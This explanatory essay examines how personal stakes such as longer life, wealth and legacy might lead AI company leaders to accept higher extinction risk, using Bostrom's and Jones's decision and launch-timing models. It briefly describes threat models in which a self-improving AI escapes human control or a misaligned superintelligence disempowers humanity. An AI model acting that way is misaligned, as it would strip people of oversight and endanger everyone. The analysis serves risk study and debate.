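# Personal stakes in near-term AGI and how much catastrophic risk its builders will accept

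## How a personal stake can raise the risk someone will accept

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter Big Technology (2025) that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down. His father died in 2006 of an illness that became curable in most cases within four years, and Amodei hopes AI will bring such cures sooner.

Amodei is one of the builders, meaning the founders, chief executives and senior researchers of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The builders are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Many of them expect to go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. Neither term is precisely defined.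 ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes AGI as a "loosely defined term", and some writers decline to draw an exact line between the two.

Several builders also say in public that this work could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and two co-founders of xAI signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They have mostly stood by it. Altman answered "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether superintelligence is still the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations from the campaign group ControlAI. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, another signatory, told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible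 of us not to talk about existential risk."

Their fears fall into two broad kinds. Criminals or a rogue state could use powerful AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a disease, or an AI that improves itself could escape human control. They worry about control because nobody has a proven method of aligning a system much cleverer than its makers, which means getting it to reliably do what responsible people want. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

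Researchers summarize all this in one number, p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The published figures do not all measure that. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has given 10% to 20% for extinction within three decades. Amodei's 25% is his chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes most people survive. Axios adds that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that some critics have dismissed the warnings as a way to stir up excitement about the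 industry. So a builder's public figure may not reflect what that builder privately believes.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman agreed that development should go slower than it could but added that this did not mean stopping. So both men think AGI might be disastrous and are still building it.

### Longer life, abundance and legacy

AGI's builders may accept more catastrophic risk partly because of what they hope to gain from AGI. Three hopes come up often, and they differ enough to be discussed separately.

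The most personal stake is a longer life, and its strongest form is radical life extension, meaning medicine that slows or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could speed up biology and medicine enough for doctors to restore old people to youthful health. He then considers how long people would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Someone who dies before the treatment arrives gets nothing from it, so any delay lowers people's chance of benefiting, especially if they are old or ill.

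Abundance means great wealth for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs this growth against the risk of human extinction, asking under what conditions a society should press on with AI that might cause both. Abundance is a slightly odd personal stake for successful builders, because they are already rich. Bostrom points out that people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from an early AGI than people who are comfortable. A wealthy founder moved by abundance therefore wants it mostly for other people.

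Legacy here means a place in history as one of the people who brought AGI about. Two related motives are the wish to be the one who works out how to make a mind and the wish to be alive when it happens. Bostrom allows for such motives in a footnote that lists "glory, profit, influence" among the idiosyncratic reasons some people might have for hurrying AGI along. People compete for legacy in a way they don't compete for longer life. If Google DeepMind found a cure for ageing, it would work just as well for Amodei, but somebody else would get the credit. A person who only wants to witness AGI doesn't mind who builds it, as long as it arrives in their lifetime.

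Shares in an AI company can make its builders rich long before AGI exists, and even if it never does. So personal wealth is a reason for them to run such a company, but only indirectly a reason to want AGI.

### The break-even risk

A simple rule links these hopes to the danger. Suppose a person has to choose between building AGI now and never building it. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. Let *G* be the gain if things go well, measured against a future without AGI, and *L* the loss if things go badly, measured the same way. The expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* and the expected loss is *pL*, so the person prefers to build if

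(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *G* > *p*(*G* + *L*), and dividing by (*G* + *L*) gives the highest risk worth taking:

*p\** = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

This *p\** is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person would still prefer that AGI be built. With *G* = 9 and *L* = 1, it is 9/10, or 90%. If the person thinks the gain and the loss are equally large, it drops to 50%. Multiplying *G* and *L* by the same number does not change *p\**, so the person only has to judge how large the gain is relative to the loss, without needing a unit for the value of a life or a civilisation.

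Bostrom's simplest calculation applies this rule to years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. The gain is 1,360 years, the loss is 40, and the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, about 97%. The break-even risk is this high because *L* is small, since in this calculation each person loses only the 40 years they would have had anyway if humanity goes extinct. Bostrom therefore compares AGI to risky heart surgery, where a patient who refuses the operation also dies, only later, rather than to Russian roulette, where a healthy player risks death for no good reason.

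The rule can also be used to infer someone's stakes from their choice. If somebody believes that *p* is 25% and still prefers to build, then *G* must be worth more than a third of *L* to that person, because 0.25/0.75 is one third. Inferences from builders' public statements are shaky, because the probability they state may not be the one they believe, or may cover outcomes much milder than extinction.

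Another weakness is that few builders must choose between building AGI now and never building it. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and even a person with a very high break-even risk can consistently want that delay. If waiting a year cuts *p* by several percentage points and reduces *G* only slightly, waiting is the better bet. But for someone who does not expect to live many more years, even a short delay may remove much of *G*.

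### Different values or a distorted estimate

A personal stake can affect this rule in two ways. The first is a preference difference, where two people agree on the probabilities but put different values on *G* or *L*. The second is biased estimation, where a person's wishes push their probabilities away from the evidence. People usually suspect that hope makes someone underestimate *p*, but it can also make them overestimate *G*, for example by persuading them that a cure for ageing would follow AGI within five years when the evidence points to fifty.

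The largest difference in preferences concerns whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose matter morally. On the impersonal view, the loss of people who would otherwise have lived matters too, and extinction would prevent all future generations. Suppose the person with *G* = 9 and *L* = 1 comes to count future generations as a further loss of 990. *L* rises to 991, and the break-even risk falls from 90% to 0.9%. The drop can be smaller, because a good AGI might also protect future generations from other dangers, which would raise *G*. Bostrom's 97% applies only to the person-affecting view, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

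Pure time preference, a second form, means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, apart from any doubt about living to enjoy it. At 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as his medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. This greatly reduces the value of living to 1,400 but has much less effect on the loss of the next few decades. In the simple now-or-never choice, an impatient person who looks only at length of life should therefore accept less risk.

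People also differ in risk aversion, written γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption or extra years lose value as one has more of them. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. If every year counted equally, *G* would equal *L* in that bet and the break-even risk would be 50%, making the flip a fair gamble. Refusing it suggests that people value the added years less than the years they already expect. The higher a person's γ, the less a very long life or a very large fortune is worth to them, and the lower their break-even risk.

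Four hypothetical people show why the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. In this example, a fair reading of the evidence supports a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| Person | Believed *p* | *G* | *L* | Break-even risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no special stake in AGI | 25% | 1 | 4 | 20% | Does not build |
| Values a long life more highly | 25% | 2 | 4 | 33% | Builds |
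| Hopes for a long life, and so underrates the danger | 10% | 1 | 4 | 20% | Builds |
| Hopes for a long life, and so overrates what AGI would deliver | 25% | 2 (should be 1) | 4 | 33% | Builds |

The last three people do the same thing, and each could give the same speech about curing disease. The second and fourth have identical numbers in the table and differ only in where the 2 came from. One cares more about the same result, while the other expects a better result than the evidence supports.

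Bostrom also points out that the public's stated wishes about when AGI should arrive need not match what would be best for them, because groups may hold different beliefs about how risky it is or how good life would be afterwards. People may also care about their grandchildren or generations not yet born.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Better evidence, or an estimate from someone with nothing to gain, can in principle correct a builder who underrates the danger. Neither will change the mind of a builder who accepts more risk because they value a long life more, since they have made no mistake about the facts. The dispute is then about whether a few people may act on their own values when everybody bears the risk. A builder may also have both unusual values and an overly optimistic estimate of the danger, each reinforcing the other.

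Someone with ordinary values and a sober estimate of the risk could also work on AGI because they believe that others will build it anyway and that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as Amodei puts it.

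## Models of the trade between longer life and the risk of extinction

The 97% break-even risk comes from the simplest of several models in Bostrom's working paper, and it depends heavily on how long people would live after a good launch. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did nothing about ageing, so that people with 40 years left had 60 instead, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Someone who expects AGI only to cure diseases should therefore accept far less risk than someone who expects it to end ageing.

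Life after AGI might also be better. Bostrom allows for this with quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics in which a year twice as good counts as two. If the 60 years were twice as good as life today, the 33% would rise to 67%, and if they were ten times as good, to 93%. He notes a similar effect in Jones's growth model, where people tolerate much more risk once AI can prevent deaths as well as raise incomes.

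Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, criticized the 97% figure on several grounds. One pointed out that the calculation treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for 1,400 years for the rest, a bargain most people would find horrible. Bostrom answered that he never meant to call 97% "acceptable", only to show that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the expected years are the same.

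Extinction is the only bad outcome in this calculation. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make the tolerable chance of misalignment even higher than 97%. But survivors could be worse off than the dead. One commenter feared that powerful people would align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all catastrophes left people alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a good year would have been good, the break-even risk would fall to 1,360/2,100, or about 65%. Another reader defended leaving such futures out because Bostrom had limited himself to ordinary considerations, and a third replied that fates worse than death happen every day.

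Unequal access matters even more for judging builders' motives, because Bostrom assumes everyone gains the same 1,400 years. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires gained them. The average gain would then be a few hours per person, and nobody else would have a reason to accept the danger. Between these extremes, a person with a 10% chance of getting the treatment has a break-even risk of about 77%, and a person with a 1% chance has one of about 25%. AGI's builders are rich and close to the technology, so they can expect to be treated early, and a break-even risk of 97% fits them better than it fits most people. Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits outside the paper's scope, though he mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionately.

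### Choosing when to launch

Bostrom next asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. He assumes that before AGI everyone has the same yearly risk of death, *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years on average. After a good launch the risk falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400, about 0.07%. Launching today would cause extinction with probability *p*₀, and safety research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining danger each year. After *t* years the danger is

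*p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the best launch time:

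*t\** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If the starting risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, *r* is 0.105. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 0.67 years, about eight months. Rearranging the formula shows that the best time to launch is as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is 18.6% here whatever the starting risk. Above that threshold, another year of safety work adds more to a person's chance of reaching the good future than a year of ordinary mortality takes away.

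If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% of its current value each year, it is best to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 32%. Life expectancy at the outset is then 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6%, but 63% of people would die before the launch, and life expectancy at the outset would be only about 507 years.

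Selfish people lose very little by missing the best date. In the eight-month example, launching immediately gives 1,120.0 expected years and waiting eight months gives 1,120.8. Waiting three years gives 1,112, a loss of less than 1%, and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6% to 14.6%.

The rate of safety progress has a much larger effect, and the best wait first lengthens and then shortens as progress speeds up. At a 20% starting risk, people who expect progress of 5% a year should launch now, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. At 10% a year they should wait eight months, and at 50% a year 2.6 years. At 99% a year they should wait only nine and a half months, because the risk falls so quickly. Bostrom does not estimate the true rate and tries values from 0% to 99%. So a selfish builder who expects little progress from alignment research has a reason to hurry, provided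 the risk is not already close to 97%.

Bostrom lists the wrong wait for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. He gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. A commenter who recoded the model got 31.4 years, which matches the formula: ln(0.95 × 0.03505/0.02429)/0.01005 ≈ 31.4. The error affects one extreme case and none of the paper's conclusions.

Other readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. One said that a million or a billion years would have made "launch immediately" the answer for nearly every setting. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of AI risk, and advised readers not to focus on exact figures. But the objection is wrong about the timing model. Even if people never died after a good launch, the eight-month wait would shrink only to about five months, because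 the threshold depends on the difference between *m*₀ and *m*₁, and *m*₁ is already close to zero.

Assuming fewer years of life after a good launch changes the best wait far more. If people had 100 years to live after a good launch, the best wait would be about five years, and if they had 60, it would be almost 11. A builder who, out of hope, dismisses these modest outcomes too quickly will therefore launch years too early by their own standards.

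The model does not postpone the launch forever. If it recommends waiting three years, the remaining wait after one year is two, because the danger will have fallen in the meantime. Another commenter suspected that the delay would never end, since people alive a year from now will also have 40 years left on average and so would also get the answer "wait three years".

### Age and the yearly risk of death

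Bostrom argues that older people lose more from delay, but he does not run his model for different ages. The waits in the next table come from putting other remaining lifespans into his formula, assuming safety progress of 10% a year and 1,400 years of life after a good launch.

| Remaining years without AGI | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
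|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |
| 50 | 15% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 65% | none | none |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI, care equally about their own lives, and still disagree about when to launch it because one of them is 30 years older. At a 20% starting risk, everyone with less than about 37 years left to live should want an immediate launch.

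These waits are probably too short because they assume a constant 2.5% risk of death, and nobody's real risk is constant. The constant rate spreads the deaths of old age evenly over the next few decades, which makes the next few years look much more dangerous than they are for most people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk that Bostrom assumes for everybody after a good launch. Judged by length of life alone, they gain nothing by hurrying until ageing starts to raise that risk.

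Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the eight billion now alive. The loss from delaying a launch by one year is the deaths in that year, so the formula should use the current death rate, which is about a third of 2.5%. With 0.8%, the eight-month wait becomes almost 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even a rate of 1.2% gives about seven years. A purely selfish world population should therefore be more patient than the paper's simplest timing results suggest, while the very old and the gravely ill should be less patient than the average.

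A person's age does not determine how much risk they will accept. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, gives his age as 58, wonders whether AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". If he has 25 years left and safety progress is 10% a year, then under the formula he should launch at a risk of 27%. He may object because he thinks the risk is far higher, or because he is not choosing only for himself.

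Bostrom adds an argument for giving extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Such people tend to gain most from an early AGI, so prioritarians should generally want it sooner. One exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. This view would greatly reduce the gain from AGI and favour a long wait. He rejects it because he thinks people value late years less only when those years bring illness, loneliness and decline, which are absent from the world he imagines.

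He also worries about the opposite mistake. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never come. He thinks competition between AI developers would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

### Impatience, a better life and risk aversion

If the only gain is a longer life, pure time preference favours waiting rather than hurrying, because it shrinks the distant gain far more than the near loss. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, and 40 expected years count as about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. In the now-or-never choice, this lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%.

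The timing formula changes in one place. With a discount rate ρ, the best wait becomes

*t\** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and a larger ρ makes the logarithm larger. At 3%, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. The nine-year wait, for a 50% risk and 5% progress, becomes about 15 years. Where safety work barely helps, the waits become absurd: with a 50% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, people who do not discount should launch at once, and people who discount at 3% should wait 142 years, which for anyone alive today means never.

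A better life after AGI can reverse this, because the improvement begins right after the launch and an impatient person does not want to wait for it. Bostrom says only that the gap in quality must be "sufficiently large", but his formula gives the exact threshold. Impatience favours an earlier launch once life after AGI is more than 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*r* times as good as life now. This threshold is 1.23 if progress is 10% a year and 3.4 if it is 1% a year. Impatience should therefore make a builder more cautious if they hope only for a longer life, but may make them less cautious if they also hope for great abundance.

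A better life after launch raises the acceptable risk only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, nobody should launch at a risk above 34%, even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because a short wait would still raise their chance of reaching it.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Bostrom models it with a standard curve on which the value of *x* quality-adjusted years is proportional to *x*^(1 − γ), and he takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. The next table gives his waits for progress of 10% a year as he adds each assumption to the previous ones.

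| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Add life twice as good after AGI | none | 6.7 years |
| Add risk aversion of γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With all the assumptions in place, people launch when the risk has fallen to 20.6% if it started at 50%, and to 17.9% if it started at 20%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall picture much.

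But γ = 0.26 describes a fairly bold person, who would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining years. That is only a little more cautious than taking the coin flip that Bostrom says few people would take. Someone who would accept at most a 13% chance would have a γ of about 0.8, and their break-even risk in the now-or-never choice between 40 years and 1,400, without discounting, would be 51% rather than 97%. The studies behind 0.26 presumably asked people about ordinary human lifespans, and nobody knows how well the curve describes feelings about living for centuries.

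### A pause after AGI exists

The modelling so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve in bursts, so he builds a two-phase model. Phase 1 runs from now until developers could first deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before the full launch. During Phase 1 researchers can study only weaker systems, so he assumes that the danger falls by 5% or 10% a year. In Phase 2 they have the real system to study and to use as a research assistant, and he assumes a "safety windfall". The danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then at 25% for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%.

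With AGI five years away, progress of 10% a year in Phase 1 and a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 3.6 months, the length of the first burst. If the starting risk is 50%, it lasts 1.3 years, the length of both bursts together. Both results assume a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and γ = 0.26.

Bostrom then lets people shorten Phase 1 as well. In this version of the model, people facing a starting risk of 20% should skip the five years entirely, get AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. Those 1.3 years remove about 48% of the risk, compared with about 41% for the five years before AGI. Waiting for AGI is a poor use of time if researchers learn most from the finished system.

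Bostrom concludes from this that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down just before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The conclusion depends on the windfall, which Bostrom supports with reasons but no measurements. It also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. One commenter compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second. Bostrom says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and that this kind of voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up. A three-month lead would not cover a pause of 1.3 years, so the plan may need an agreement that rivals have not yet made.

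Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses, especially early ones. He lists ways they might backfire, such as pushing AI development into less careful countries or the military, or becoming permanent bans. A commenter replied that most of these describe a failed pause and are weak objections to a successful one. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

He also models a launch date that depends on safety tests. People begin without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 99%, run a test whenever safety work has cut the danger by another fifth, and launch sooner if the system keeps passing. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help: with AGI five years away and 10% progress, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

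### Other ways to live longer

The case for hurrying weakens if people can live longer without AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when the danger would be minimal, because most people living today would still be alive to benefit. He also tests a more extreme case in which deaths fall to the post-AGI level as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI is possible now, the risk is 50%, and people discount the future at 3% a year, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it grows to 14.9 years.

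A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, although he admits that it would change his answer considerably and he models almost everything else carefully. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, that any treatment would take time to reach enough people worldwide, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The last point is a reason for a late pause, since the AI systems available by then might be helping with ageing.

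The paper leaves out cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Several commenters found that strange, because cryonics also offers the possibility of a much longer life and, if it fails, harms only people who would have died anyway. It would make delay less harmful too. If each person who died before the launch had an even chance of being revived if the launch went well, the eight-month wait would become about seven years.

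Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would lengthen the optimal wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, and that the main obstacle is social, since almost nobody signs up. That answer is fair for the world's population but weaker for a wealthy builder, who can arrange and pay for preservation and would then have less personal reason to hurry.

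### How much a little concern for others changes

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model that Binder published in 2021, which considers humanity's survival instead of one person's. Waiting carries the risk that a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is λ a year, and AI risk falls at the rate *r*, humanity should launch when AI risk reaches λ/(λ + *r*). If λ is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%.

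Selfish actors should take much larger risks, because any one person, company or government is more likely to perish in a given year than humanity is. Someone facing a 1% yearly risk should accept about a 9% risk of catastrophe at launch. Bostrom's yearly risk of 2.5% gives about 19%, almost the same as his own threshold, because the two formulas differ only in *m*₁.

Binder concluded from this that better safety research can raise the total risk if the people who decide count only their own lives. Suppose a new safety technique lowers the danger from 25% to 15%, and its inventors publish it. A selfish developer with a threshold of 19% would have waited before but will now launch, although the danger is still about 15 times what humanity as a whole should accept.

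The gap closes quickly when people care even modestly about future generations. Many commenters objected to leaving future generations out, and one tested how much the omission matters by recoding Bostrom's first timing model. The commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years.

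Under the formula, the selfish optimum gives about 1,121 expected years. Waiting 10.9 years before launch still gives 90% of that, about 1,009 years, and cuts the risk of extinction at launch by about two thirds, from 18.6% to 6.4%.

Every launch in that model moved back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every launch would move back by at least 28 years, and at starting risks of 20% or less they would still expect to live more than 550 years. The commenter admitted that the method is crude. It assumes that people delay for as long as their sacrifice allows, even where safety research is making no progress and the delay achieves nothing.

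The burden behind the 10% is also uneven. In the model, about 24% of the people now alive would die during an 11-year wait and get none of the extra centuries. At a more realistic death rate of 1% a year, about 10% would die, most of them old, so old people have the largest personal stake in an early launch.

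## Models of the trade between abundance and the risk of extinction

AGI might also make people much richer, and extra wealth enters these calculations differently from extra years. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has a social planner choose between growth and safety. The planner is a single decision-maker who wants the best for everyone and counts each person equally. In the working-paper version (Jones, 2023), the planner can run a powerful AI for some number of years, *T*, and then turn it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate *g* a year, and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction, δ. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*T*).

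Jones simplifies this by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity either dies immediately or enjoys the higher consumption forever, with no further growth. Population size and the planner's pure time preference then scale the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects the choice of *T*.

### How long to run the AI

One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* and brings a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when

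*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000.

He sets *g* at 10%, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". At 1% the ratio *g*/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life, now worth six years of consumption, is worth ten. At 2% the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so the planner never turns the AI on.

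How long it takes *v* to climb from 6 to 10 depends on γ, here a person's risk aversion about consumption. (Bostrom's 0.26 was about years of life, so the numbers are not comparable.) If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and *v* rises slowly. If γ is 2, *v* rises in a straight line with consumption. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

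| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. These planners agree on every fact about AI, so the gap between 33% and 2% comes entirely from their different preferences.

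The model is just as sensitive to errors about the danger, especially with log utility, which makes a planner more willing to gamble. Suppose the true yearly risk is 2% but the planner believes it is 1%. With log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, at a true total risk of 55%, when it should never have been turned on. With a γ of 2, the planner makes the same mistake for only 4.5 years, at a true total risk of about 9%.

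### Why a ceiling on utility matters

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With a γ of 2 and Jones's value of life, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average and death counts as zero. A year today is worth 6. Its value rises to 6.9 with ten times the consumption, 6.99 with a hundred times, and 7 with infinite consumption. AI could therefore add at most 1, while extinction would take away 6, so the break-even risk can never exceed 1/7, or about 14%.

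Log utility, 6 + ln *c*, has no such ceiling, so utility keeps rising with consumption. The next table gives the break-even risk for a now-or-never choice between permanently keeping today's consumption and permanently moving to a higher level.

| Consumption if AI goes well | Break-even risk, log utility | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13.0% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14.2% |
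| A million times today's | 70% | 14.3% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% |

The last row covers what economists call a singularity, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption reaches infinity. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking to reach it. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

The ceiling may not be fixed. Philip Trammell, an economist whom Houlden cites in a post on Jones's paper, points out that even the richest people a thousand years ago could not buy products that did not yet exist. If AI invents new kinds of goods, it may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it, and the break-even risks for a γ of 2 would then be too low.

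In Jones's second, more realistic model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, faces all of the extinction risk immediately, and compares the result with a world where consumption grows at 2% a year anyway. Because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling on utility without the risk, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 14.3% to 7.1% when γ is 2.

### Adding longer life

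In this second model Jones also lets AI halve the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He discounts the future at 1% a year on top of mortality. The break-even risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
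| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, doubling lifespans justifies far more extinction risk than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change how long people live, so the gain does not shrink as people get richer. In the formula, halving mortality makes the future about a third more valuable, which alone justifies a risk of roughly 25%.

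Giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk if AI brings only wealth. With a γ of 2, cutting the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. Concern for future people therefore does not always favour caution, although whether a planner may discount them at all is an ethical question.

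The 91% figure is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality within a century or two, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and a planner who cares about the distant future would have little reason to risk extinction for it. The second is that the birth rate stays constant, so that longer lives mean permanently faster population growth. Jones checks this with a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, and gets 50%.

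Jones's calculation, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that a planner who thought extinction was worse might accept less risk.

### What this implies for very rich builders

Jones studies a planner acting for everyone. His formulas also allow an inference about builders' selfish motives, though he does not draw it himself. With a γ of 2, a person who already consumes 1,000 times the American average, or about $40 million a year, has a utility of 6.999 out of a possible 7. The table separates the risk that person would accept for wealth from the risk they would accept for years of life.

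| Consumption today | Break-even risk for 10% growth alone | Break-even risk for halved mortality alone |
|---|---|---|
| The American average | 4.9% | 26% |
| 1,000 times the average | 0.005% | 25% |

If utility is bounded, a selfish and very rich builder should accept hardly any extinction risk for abundance, but nearly as much as anybody else for a longer life. With log utility, the contrast is weaker but remains. In the simple now-or-never choice, a tenfold increase in consumption justifies a 28% risk for the average American and about 15% for the rich person, who has more to lose.

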